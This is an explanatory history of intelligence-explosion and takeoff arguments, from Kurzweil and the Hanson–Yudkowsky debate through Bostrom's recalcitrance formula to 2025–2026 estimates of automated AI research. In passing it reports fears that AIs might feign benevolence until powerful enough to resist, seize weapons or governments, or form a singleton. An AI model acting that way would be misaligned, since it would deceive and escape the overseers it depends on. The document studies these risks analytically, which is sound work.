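The new meaning came from the American inventor Ray Kurzweil. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defined the Singularity as a future period of technological change so fast and deep that it would transform human life irreversibly. Unlike Vinge's Singularity, this period does not begin with the first superhuman mind.

Kurzweil measured progress by how quickly people replace one basic technology with another, and he thought this rate was doubling every decade. The twenty-first century would bring on the order of 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. That figure fits if each decade's progress is calculated using the rate reached at the end of that decade. Continuous doubling gives closer to 15,000 years. Either way, the total is about a thousand times the progress of the twentieth century.

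Kurzweil based his dates mostly on hardware. He expected software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s, and computers that could pass for people in conversation by the end of that decade. He put the Singularity itself in 2045, the date in the headline of the Los Angeles Times' *Futurist Sees Machines, Humans Merging in 2045*. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he combined an extrapolation of hardware with a guess about how much computing it would take to disrupt society. He expected that in the early 2030s a thousand dollars would buy about 10¹⁷ computations per second, ten times what he thought a human brain needs. By 2045, a single year's new computers would have a billion times the power of all human brains together, which he judged would be enough to disrupt society. Someone could accept his hardware projections and still choose a different year, because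 nothing distinguishes 2045 on the curve.

Kevin Kelly raised a similar objection in his essay "The Singularity Is Always Near". Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, agreed that an exponential looks the same everywhere and that the Singularity is "not a discrete event". But he argued that the size of a quantity matters as well as the shape of its curve. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet, grew from 10,000 computers to 20,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later it doubled at the same rate, from 10 million to 20 million, and changed the world. This is a good answer to the complaint about shape, but it doesn't help date the Singularity, since one still has to decide what size is large enough.

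Kurzweil expected machines to redesign themselves, faster with each cycle. But he thought this would keep the existing trend going once people became too slow to sustain it, whereas Good and Yudkowsky expected it to break the trend. His own examples fit their view better. He imagined a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster. Such researchers seem unlikely to still need ten years to double the pace of invention.

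Kurzweil answered the question of who would rule by predicting that people and machines would merge. Billions of tiny robots in the brain's capillaries would add machine intelligence to biological intelligence, and the machine part would grow until it did most of the thinking. He wrote that "future machines will be human, even if they are not biological". To people who refused the upgrade, the superhuman minds would seem like devoted servants. LessWrong Wiki's *AI takeoff* lists Kurzweil with Vinge and Moravec among those who thought a soft takeoff would be safer and easier to engineer than a hard one.

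The merger did not reassure everyone. *Runaway Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2006 reply on Kurzweil's website, argued that he "finesses" the danger by assuming that engineers will model AI on the human brain, including its morals. Engineers could copy how the brain recognises patterns without copying its motives, so the assumption needs more support than he gave it. *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil* complained that he had asked whether regulation would slow technology but not whether governments should regulate AI.

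Kurzweil kept both the 2045 date and the merger in a sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). *We Are the Borg*, a review of the sequel in The American Scholar, challenged the merger with one of his own stories. When IBM's Watson computer beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, its third guess at a body with 736 elected members was "universal suffrage", which Kurzweil took as a sign of how alien the machine's processing was. The reviewer asked how anyone could simply connect a brain to something so different. The reviewer also wrote that there is "no Moore's Law for tomatoes", because they take a certain time to grow however fast farmers exchange information.

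### A word worth forgetting

Yudkowsky had founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records. The institute's subject was the runaway, not Kurzweil's curve. In his 2007 essay on the three schools, Yudkowsky said he found it very annoying when people mashed them together into "Singularity paste". He gave each school a modest core claim and a strong one:

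| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accelerating Change | Technology feeds on itself, so the past is a poor guide to how much will change | Progress follows smooth curves, so people can date future inventions fairly precisely |
| Event Horizon | Smarter minds than ours will make the future stranger than most science fiction | Nobody can predict anything about that future |
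| Intelligence Explosion | Minds that improve intelligence can use the gain to improve it again | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, until physical limits intervene |

Yudkowsky listed Kurzweil under the accelerating change school, Vinge under the event horizon school, and Good and himself under the intelligence explosion school. He thought the schools' core claims supported one another but their strong claims tended to conflict. For example, a forecast for 2099 based on Moore's law ignores the speed-up that the intelligence explosion school expects.

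He considered a fourth meaning even worse. People picked it up from newspaper articles, and it was that some nerds believe an unspecified huge thing is going to happen. He also rejected an old Extropian FAQ's definition of the Singularity as the moment when technology develops fastest, just before it slows, because he thought nothing interesting followed from it.

Yudkowsky eventually advised people to forget the word "Singularity", which he thought had acquired unsavoury connotations, and said that the kind he worked on had little to do with Moore's law. This was a considerable change from his earlier claim that "Recursive Moore's Law" was enough. By 2010 he and his colleagues treated AI mainly as a software problem that needed new insight, and the institute gave no date for an intelligence explosion.

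The Singularity Institute dropped "Singularity" from its name in 2013 as part of a deal with Singularity University, a teaching organisation that Kurzweil had co-founded. The university had bought the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, in December 2012, and the institute agreed to change its name so that nobody would confuse the two organisations. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The sale left the term "Singularity" with Kurzweil's side, while Yudkowsky's side kept the idea of a runaway intelligence explosion. However, MIRI (2013) gave no intellectual objection to the term, and said that staff and supporters had positive associations with the old name. It also reported that researchers had said in its market research that they would feel awkward working somewhere with a name that sounded narrow or "partisan".

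### One project or many

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky spent several weeks arguing on a blog about whether an AI could "foom", their word for improving its own abilities very quickly. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts, with contributions from Carl Shulman and James Miller.

Hanson expected fast change too. In *Economics of the Singularity*, an article from earlier that year, he estimated that the human economy had doubled about every 250,000 years among hunters, every 900 years among farmers, and every 15 years since the industrial revolution. Each transition multiplied the growth rate by between 60 and 280. Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. He and Yudkowsky therefore disagreed less about how fast the world might change than about whether one project could get far ahead of everyone else, as Yudkowsky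 thought, or many would advance together, as Hanson expected.

Hanson opened by asking readers to imagine a company called UberTool that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. The company plans to keep every improvement to itself until its costs are low enough to take over most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

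Hanson then described Douglas Engelbart, who he thought had come closest to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart, a computing pioneer, proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an audience of a thousand professionals. Engelbart had the right idea decades early and a skilled team, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that traveling forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and those usually come from a big community of builders and users.

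A project is less likely to gain a large lead when progress depends on many small insights than when it depends on a few large ones. Suppose a project's quality is the number of insights it has found, and it has an even chance of finding each one. If there are four insights, one project in sixteen finds them all and is twice as good as the average. If there are 10,000, only about one project in forty is at least 2 per cent better than average. Projects can also copy each other's insights, which shrinks these leads further.

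Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools sped up too little of the work of making better tools. If typing and searching take up a tenth of a researcher's time, a tool that makes them ten times faster saves only 9 per cent of the total time. The researcher's brain, which does the rest, stays the same. An AI that improved its own thinking would speed up the other nine-tenths as well. He used the term "recursivity" for how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. Hanson said he wasn't sure he understood the term, and he saw no reason why AIs should build on past wins more easily than human teams with tools.

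They also drew different lessons from history. Hanson thought the origin of life had been extremely unequal, since our form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of any other. He thought farming and industry were much less unequal, mainly because information leaked more easily and people could copy a neighbour's crops or a rival's machines. If the next great innovation leaked as easily, no single project would dominate.

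Yudkowsky thought farming set "too low a standard" as a precedent. He pointed instead to the first self-copying molecules and the human brain, each of which led to what he called a takeover of the world. Chimpanzees could not copy the human brain by watching people use it. Kurzweil had estimated the genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees at a few hundred thousand bytes, which makes it at least conceivable that a small change in design could have an enormous effect.

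Hanson and Yudkowsky each chose the events that suited his argument, from only about four available. The origin of life and the human brain show that a winner can far outpace its competitors when they cannot copy its design. AI software is easier to copy than a brain, which favours Hanson's position. Yudkowsky answered that projects with very different designs would gain less from each other's ideas. He also expected projects to share less if they thought the first to succeed would win everything. Whether one project pulls ahead therefore depends on whether it improves faster than its secrets leak, and the historical cases provide no figure for either rate.

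### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, set out the argument so that other philosophers could attack it one line at a time. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), he used "AI" for a machine of at least human intelligence and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" was at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

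1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line applies only if nothing such as a disaster or a decision to stop intervenes. Chalmers allowed plenty of time, using "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades.

He supported the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to emulate. He also argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. The second premise depends on people building the first AI by an "extendible method", which he defined, as quoted by Muehlhauser and Salamon, as one "that can easily be improved, yielding more intelligent systems". Having children produces human-level intelligence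 but is not extendible, because doing it more carefully does not produce geniuses. Uploading a brain exactly has a similar problem, since a more exact copy is no more intelligent than the original.

Critics of the intelligence explosion argument have mostly attacked the third premise, because it holds only if the gains continue from one generation to the next. Chalmers called the necessary assumption the proportionality thesis: an increase in a designer's intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the intelligence of what it can design. Hanson had assumed the opposite in 1998, that each improvement would be harder than the last.

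If the first AI+ is 10 per cent more intelligent than a human and each later generation improves on the last by 10 per cent, the fiftieth is 117 times as intelligent as a human. If the gain instead halves each generation, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5, intelligence levels off about 21 per cent above the human level. If the gain shrinks more slowly, from 10 per cent to 5 to 3⅓ to 2½, intelligence grows without limit, but it takes about 600 generations to reach twice the human level.

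Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was motivational, meaning that people or machines might choose not to continue. His argument also gives little support to a hard takeoff. If each of the fifty 10 per cent steps took a year, the whole series would take half a century.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Chalmers later wrote that the proportionality thesis was the key issue. Yudkowsky (2013) quoted this in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* and treated the issue as a question about investment. An AI can use its thinking to get faster hardware, more hardware or better algorithms, which then let it do more thinking. Yudkowsky asked how large these returns are and whether they persist as the AI keeps reinvesting.

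He illustrated the question with the first artificial nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in a Chicago rackets court on 2 December 1942. The reaction depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. When k is below 1, the reaction dies away. Fermi had calculated that k would pass 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium bricks, so his team held the reaction back with neutron-absorbing rods and then pulled one out a little at a time. Each time, the neutron level rose and settled. After the last pull, k was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down 28 minutes later.

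The doubling was slow because 0.6 per cent of the neutrons arrive late. If k had been 1.0006 for the prompt neutrons alone, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Two reactions with the same k can differ in speed by a factor of more than a thousand because of the delay. An AI that has to wait for a new chip factory resembles the slow reaction, and one that can rewrite its own code or take over existing computers resembles the fast one. Yudkowsky had compared returns with a threshold in 1998, but the pile analogy added the delay between one improvement and the next. He stressed that Fermi knew when to stop because he understood uranium, and that nobody understood thinking that well.

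He described three possibilities, which he treated as points along a spectrum.

In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1. Each equal step in performance takes many times more work than the last, so a million units of work might bring a gain of only 6, the base-10 logarithm of a million. Adding those 6 units to the next million raises the gain only to 6.000003. People could build a machine as clever as von Neumann, but a million such machines would achieve little more than one, and hiring people would be cheaper. Moore's law would end because faster chips would no longer be worth the cost of a factory.

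In an "intelligence combustion", k is just above 1, as it seems to have been for the world economy. AIs would take over more and more work as they became cheaper, and growth would accelerate until the economy's doubling time was between a month and a year. No single AI would matter much in a world of seven billion people. Yudkowsky roughly attributed this view to Hanson, who had not confirmed that he held it.

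In an "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1 and the delays are short. Yudkowsky's main evidence for this was human evolution. Natural selection did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains apparently did not become drastically harder to produce. People had also invented farming, science and computers without being able to use these advances to make their own brains larger or faster, which an AI could do.

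The evolutionary evidence is relevant because it concerns how hard it is to improve a mind, whereas Hanson's examples mostly concern what minds of a fixed design can do. But natural selection is very different from engineering, and selection for intelligence may have become stronger as early humans came to depend on intelligence. If so, the later steps could have been harder without taking longer. Yudkowsky called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified" and didn't claim to have settled the question. He proposed that each side write down its curve of returns and say which historical facts would refute it, much as Mitchell Porter had suggested in the 1998 debate.

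### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom wrote the question as a fraction:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort put into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first people supply nearly all the effort. As the system becomes more capable, it does more of the work of improving itself, and after the "crossover" it contributes more than everyone else combined.

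Suppose a system has passed that point and does essentially all the work, so that its optimisation power equals its own intelligence, I. Start I at 1 and recalcitrance at 2, so that the system initially improves by half a unit a year. The outcome depends on what happens to recalcitrance as I grows:

| When intelligence doubles, recalcitrance | After 1 year | After 1.9 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
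| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halves | 2 | 20 | no value | no value |
| Stays the same | 1.6 | 2.6 | 12 | 148 |
| Doubles | 1.5 | 1.95 | 3.5 | 6 |
| Quadruples | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.3 |

With constant recalcitrance, the equation is dI/dt = I/2, and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance is 2/I, the equation becomes dI/dt = I²/2, which has the same squared term as Solomonoff's, and I goes to infinity after two years. In the third row, I grows by a steady half unit a year, and in the fourth its growth keeps slowing.

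Even when recalcitrance is constant, each doubling of intelligence takes twice as much work as the last. If recalcitrance is fixed at 2, going from an intelligence of 1 to 2 takes two units of work, and going from 2 to 4 takes four. This rising difficulty turned Yudkowsky's four-year sum into an ordinary exponential. Recalcitrance has to halve each time intelligence doubles for every doubling to take the same amount of work, as he had assumed in 1996.

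The calculation can also include people's contribution. If recalcitrance falls as in the first row, and people working alone would double the system's intelligence every 18 months, then its intelligence becomes infinite exactly 18 months after the crossover, whatever the size of the team. Eleven weeks before that point, the system is doing ten times as much of the work as people are, and eight days before it, a hundred times as much. Bostrom defines a fast takeoff as one that lasts minutes, hours or days, and a medium takeoff as one that lasts months or years, so this is a medium takeoff with a fast one at the end.

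Bostrom had several reasons to expect low recalcitrance. The software might lack only one piece, and once someone supplied it, the machine could read a vast library of existing text. There might also be plenty of spare hardware. Yudkowsky and colleagues had made this last point in 2010, writing that there might be a "glut of hardware" on which to run many fast copies by the time the software was ready. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, reports Bostrom's conclusion that a fast or medium takeoff looks likely, though he could not rule out a slow one. The guide calls this one of the most controversial arguments in the book, and its writer did not think it held.

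One problem is that the machine can gain from spare hardware and unread books only once. A project that starts with 1 per cent of the world's computers can grow a hundredfold by taking over the rest, but after that somebody has to build more. Recalcitrance would therefore be low for a while and then rise. Yudkowsky argued in 2013 that an AI at that stage would be clever enough to invent a new way of making hardware, but the equation provides no evidence for that.

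Bostrom's formula is true by definition, because recalcitrance is defined as whatever relates effort to improvement. To make a prediction with it, someone must specify how recalcitrance changes. Bostrom had no measurements of this, but his formula identified recalcitrance as the quantity people would have to measure.

### From hope to fear

Those who still expected runaway self-improvement also changed their minds about whether it was desirable. By 2010 Yudkowsky, who had once urged everyone to hurry it along, was working at an institute whose stated aim was to reduce the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. He and his colleagues feared indifferent machines rather than resentful ones, and thought that such AIs might pretend to be benevolent until they were powerful enough to stop. They still hoped that a well-designed AI could end disease and reduce the danger of nuclear war.

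His argument for a fast takeoff survived this change almost intact, but he now saw such a takeoff as a risk. He no longer trusted intelligence to produce good values, and a hard takeoff would leave people no time to correct a mistake in the machine's goals. In 2013 he still wrote that a hard takeoff was not necessarily bad, because the outcome depended on those goals. Bostrom was gloomier, and argued that the default outcome of an intelligence explosion could well be the end of humanity unless people solved the control problem beforehand.

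Kurzweil remained hopeful throughout this period, and his expectation of merging with the machines gave him reason to be. Vinge had already feared the Singularity in 1993 but saw little hope of preventing it, whereas Bostrom treated the danger as a technical problem that people might solve in time.

| | Vinge, 1993 | Yudkowsky, 1998 | Bostrom, 2014 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cause | Superhuman minds solve problems faster and create still better minds | A seed AI rewrites itself, and each gain leads to others | Design effort grows with the system's intelligence while recalcitrance stays low or falls |
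| Routes | AI, networks that wake up, links between brains and computers, biology; improving people looks easiest | Seed AI, then nanotechnology for faster hardware | AI, uploads, biology, brain links and networks; AI looks likeliest to get there first |
| Speed | Perhaps days or months, by analogy with the rise of humankind | An hour to a year once a transhuman AI exists; the last stage perhaps a fraction of a second | Probably minutes to years; decades possible |
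| Predictability | Earlier models fail and only analogies remain | Beyond human understanding, though he expected the minds to pursue whatever is truly good | Partly predictable, because most goals give a machine reasons to seek resources and protect itself |
| Who rules | Superhuman minds, perhaps with no clear boundaries between them; people are not in charge | Superintelligence, which might even choose the laws of motion in simulated worlds | Probably a singleton after a fast takeoff; perhaps several powers after a slow one |
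| Attitude | Fear mixed with fascination; prevention looks hopeless | Welcome, even at humanity's expense | Fear; people should solve the control problem first |

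## Measured and modelled takeoff, 2015 to 2026

Bostrom's formula did not specify how recalcitrance changes as a machine improves, and in 2014 nobody had good figures for it. Even the length of a takeoff was hard to discuss, because nobody had settled when one starts or finishes. AI Impacts described Bostrom's slow, moderate and fast takeoffs but noted that the criteria for saying one had happened were "generally ambiguous". Over the next twelve years, researchers turned to narrower questions with numerical answers, and by 2026 AI companies were publishing some of those answers.

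### Christiano's test

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test based only on world output. He called a takeoff slow if output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one.

Christiano's "slow" takeoff would still be the fastest economic growth in history. An economy that doubles in four years grows by 19 per cent a year, whereas the world economy grows by about 3 per cent and takes more than twenty years to double. Much of this slow takeoff could fit into what the Extropians would have called a hard takeoff.

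He expected a slow takeoff because a slightly worse version of a machine is easier to build than the machine itself, so somebody will probably build it first. If the final version would transform the world, the slightly worse one should already do much of that, and growth should speed up before the most powerful systems arrive. The argument requires the worse version to exist long enough to have these effects. Fermi's nuclear pile, for example, was almost critical for too short a time before it became critical for that stage to have an economic effect.

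A takeoff can pass the test and still feel abrupt. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a LessWrong post, describes an economy in which AI can do anything people can and AI output triples every year. Starting at about 1 per cent of human output, AI reaches 4, 11, 33 and then 100 per cent in successive years, and 300 per cent the year after. Total output roughly doubles over the first four years, and slight growth in human output completes the doubling. It doubles again in the fifth year, from twice the human amount to four times. This therefore counts as a slow takeoff, even though AI goes from a hundredth of human output to three times as much in five years.

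Christiano's test gave the two sides something definite to disagree about, but nobody can apply it until economic output has doubled in a year. Output could also rise too late to warn of trouble, since a machine might gain control of weapons or governments before it added much to the economy. To forecast takeoff, researchers needed to model the inputs.

### From tasks to takeoff

Tom Davidson built such a model for Open Philanthropy in 2023. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) counts it among the foundations of the economic literature on the subject. Davidson measured takeoff as the time between AI that can automate 20 per cent of tasks and AI that can automate all of them. His model estimates how much additional effective compute is needed to get from the first to the second, and how quickly developers can supply it. Effective compute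 is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, so better software counts as if it were more chips.

| Case | Extra effective compute needed | Growth per year | Time from 20 to 100 per cent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aggressive | 10 times | 100 times | 6 months |
| Median | About 3,000 times | 20 times | About 3 years |
| Conservative | 100 million times | 3 times | 16 years |

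The median takeoff takes only about three years, even though the model contains no sudden breakthroughs. The range is wide because nobody knows how much harder the last tasks are than the first. The 20 per cent starting point is arbitrary, and a higher one would make every takeoff look shorter.

### What r measures

In 2025 Davidson and his colleagues at Forethought examined the narrower question of whether AI could improve AI software fast enough to cause runaway progress without new chips. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, distinguishes this software feedback loop from two others, one through chip design and one through chip manufacturing. The software loop is the fastest because it doesn't have to wait for chip factories.

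Eth and Davidson (2025) argued in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that this loop could overcome diminishing returns. Whether it does depends on r, the number of times software ability doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Software ability can mean the number of equally good AI researchers that a fixed stock of computers can run.

Suppose r is 1.2. One doubling of software then requires the total research ever done to grow by a factor of 2^(1/1.2), or 1.78. Each new doubling needs 1.78 times as much work as the last. But if AI does all the research, the previous doubling has also provided twice as many researchers. The time for each doubling is therefore 1.78 ÷ 2, or 0.89, of the time for the one before. In general it is

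2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

Successive doublings get shorter when r is above 1 and longer when it is below 1. The last column of the table is based on a first doubling of four and a half months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double training efficiency.

| r | Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings, about a thousandfold |
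| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 2.69 | 1.35 | 20 years |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 years 9 months |
| 1.2 | 1.78 | 0.89 | 2 years 4 months |
| 1.9 | 1.44 | 0.72 | 1 year 3 months |

Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing about the second column in 1996, and Yudkowsky's four-year sum corresponds to an infinite r.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) turned the idea into a forecast. Besides r, its model uses the initial speed-up when AI takes over the research, the loss when many researchers work in parallel, and the distance to the limits of software. According to Forethought's summary, Davidson and Houlden put the chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one at about 60 per cent, and of compressing more than ten years at about 20 per cent. Years of progress are measured at the recent pace, which includes gains from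 growing computing power.

Their summary on the Effective Altruism Forum illustrates a millionfold gain with an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. The gain might turn 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts, each thinking at 30 times human speed, into 30 million superhuman AIs thinking at 120 times human speed. They called the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its specific numbers. The limits are especially uncertain. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one author said he had estimated them by interviewing people about how far efficiency might rise beyond that of the brain. He accepted that the range should be much wider, with more probability on very dramatic explosions.

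Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that models of this kind mostly count how many AI workers a computer can run, not how intelligent each one is. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion". The models may understate the possible change, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. But they leave out the step from human-level to superhuman minds, which More had doubted in 1998 and Vinge had barely argued for.

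### Estimates of r

The main published estimates come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI research in 2025. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give their central values as between 1.2 and 1.9, all on the accelerating side. The 90 per cent intervals are much less decisive:

- 0.73 to 2.09
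- 0.38 to 2.71
- 1.07 to 3.21

Only the last excludes an r below 1. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in each subfield. In 1998 Hanson had asked the Extropians for figures on the number of computer researchers, and these counts finally provided some. But the number of authors is an imperfect measure of research effort. If a subfield borrows ideas from neighbouring ones whose workforce grows at a different rate, the estimate of r will be too high or too low.

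Chan and colleagues used the averages of these estimates to calculate how quickly progress might accelerate under full automation. Their equation, simplified to leave out shortages of computing power and data, is

dA/dt = c·A^(1 + λ − β)

where A is the quality of the software, λ measures how much faster discoveries come when the workforce grows, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Here r is λ ÷ β. With λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, each doubling of A takes about 76 per cent as long as the last. The pace of progress becomes ten times faster in about 17 months, by which time a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take five weeks.

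A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. At that value, doubling the workforce multiplies the rate of discovery by 2.6, whereas economists usually expect the rate to less than double because researchers duplicate each other's work. One possible explanation is that computing power was growing at the same time and the estimate of λ includes some of its effect. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, each doubling takes 82 per cent as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months. The forecast still holds with this lower λ, but it would not hold if r were 0.9.

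Chan and colleagues gave reasons why r might differ from the estimates. If the transformer, the design behind modern language models, gives large gains only with a lot of computing power, then some of the progress since its invention came from having more chips. The true r would then be lower for an AI working with a fixed number of chips. But the estimates mostly ignore improvements made after a model's initial training, which could make r higher. Economists have also tested such equations only on growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates in question.

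### Chips, experiments and waiting

The table for r assumes that only researchers are scarce. AI researchers also need a lot of computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about a tenth of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. A million automated researchers with the same chips as before might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

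A shortage of computing power for experiments would slow AI research more if the experiments had to be large. If useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion. More efficient algorithms would not help, because they would make the largest training runs more efficient too, and the experiments would have to keep up. The constraint is much weaker if researchers can learn what works on a large model from tests on small ones, which they can already do to some extent. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily labour could replace experimental computing, but their results were inconclusive.

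A feedback loop can also accelerate for a while and then stall. Suppose training an AI involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI researchers become very good at improving one of them. Even if that process eventually needs no computing power, the other still needs half of the original total, so efficiency at most doubles. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt" and consider some likely, because AI will probably be better at tasks where it can check the result quickly.

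Training time is another constraint. Chan and colleagues report that the largest training runs can take three months or more. If each new model took a fixed three months, there would be four generations a year however clever the researchers became, which by Ord's argument rules out infinite growth at a finite date. Each generation could still be much better than the last. Developers can also improve a model without retraining it from scratch, and more efficient methods can shorten training. Eth and Davidson thought such workarounds could still allow a runaway, but Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much they would help.

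### What the companies reported

In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published figures from its own research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement strictly, as an AI system designing and developing its successor with full autonomy, and adds, "We are not there yet". Claude was already writing over 80 per cent of the code the company merged, compared with a few per cent in early 2025. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the company also reported that its engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024.

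Lines of code are a poor measure of research, because a program can write many lines that nobody needs. The report also includes a more relevant test, in which Anthropic compared Claude with human researchers at choosing the next step in AI research. The best Claude model of April 2026 made the better choice 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. However, Anthropic was judging its own product. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message* raised the possibility of marketing hype, and suggested that the hidden message was a need for more computing power.

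In September the company followed this with its R&D Automation Index, an estimate of how much of its AI research Claude carries out with only high-level human supervision. The share rose from 1 per cent in March to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic based these figures on ratings by its own models, which also did the work.

The rise is striking, but the share of the work does not measure the speed of progress. If the 26 per cent had taken no time, and people had done the other 74 per cent at their usual speed, the work as a whole would have gone only 1.35 times as fast. Yudkowsky made the same point about Engelbart's tools in 2008. The true gain may be larger, because Claude also helps people with the remaining 74 per cent and the index does not measure that help.

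OpenAI published similar evidence. In July it reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. In September, a chart from the company showed the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to around 600 dollars in late August (Willison 2026). Most of the increase came after late July, and the programmer Simon Willison guessed that staff had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The spending shows that researchers find the agents worth paying for, but it doesn't measure how much sooner their projects finish. Chan and colleagues point out that the model still failed some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers could complete in hours or days.

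### A threshold of 15 per cent

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether such gains were enough for a runaway. They asked about self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up even if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stay the same. They avoided "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because people used it for everything from any feedback at all to full autonomy.

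Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in AI from better algorithms > 1

For the first, they compared how fast algorithmic efficiency and total research inputs had been growing. Both had been roughly tripling each year, which gives a return of 1. For the third, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many tests into one scale. A 1 per cent improvement in algorithms adds about 0.065 points on that scale. To keep up the pace, that gain must raise research effort by 1 per cent, so the threshold is a rise of about 15 per cent for each full point.

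They estimated the actual figure from the 16-point gain between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Over roughly that period, Anthropic's staff went from seeing little clear benefit to reporting a fourfold increase in productivity, or about 9 per cent a point, compounded. A gain of 15 per cent a point would have made them more than nine times as productive. On this estimate, the loop was contributing to progress but was not strong enough to accelerate by itself.

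Even the fourfold gain is probably too high, since people are bad at judging how much a tool helps them. A 2025 study of experienced programmers found that AI had slowed them down. In a 2026 survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or only about 2 to 4 per cent a point if spread over the same range. However, Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to keep rising because better models can take over more of the work.

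The threshold is at least as uncertain as the gain, because estimates of how quickly algorithms improve vary widely. One study estimates that they improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. With research inputs still tripling, that would raise the return to research to about 2.1 and reduce the threshold to 7 per cent, which the fourfold figure would pass. Another study found that efficiency in the first stage of training improves only 2.5-fold a year in the largest models, which would raise the threshold to about 18 per cent. This one disputed input can therefore change the answer. Two of the researchers called the calibration "very loose" in a note on the work, METR (2026), and wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

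They also thought algorithms could improve at a runaway pace inside the laboratories without transforming the wider economy. AI might become superb at tasks with a quick, clear measure of success, such as making a program run faster, but remain mediocre at messier work.

### The September paper

Chan and colleagues published their assessment on 28 September 2026. Its 22 authors include the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They define an intelligence explosion as an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. This is weaker than the infinity in Solomonoff's equations, and institutions could at least observe it while it was happening.

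They estimated the size of an automated workforce to show what full automation would add. OpenAI alone could generate about ten trillion tokens a day (a token is a piece of text about as long as a short word). An AI uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher a day, so this output would match the daily work of 20 million researchers. They allow a factor of ten either way and assume that an AI of expert ability costs no more to run than current systems. The leading companies employ thousands of researchers, so even the lowest estimate, two million, is hundreds of times larger.

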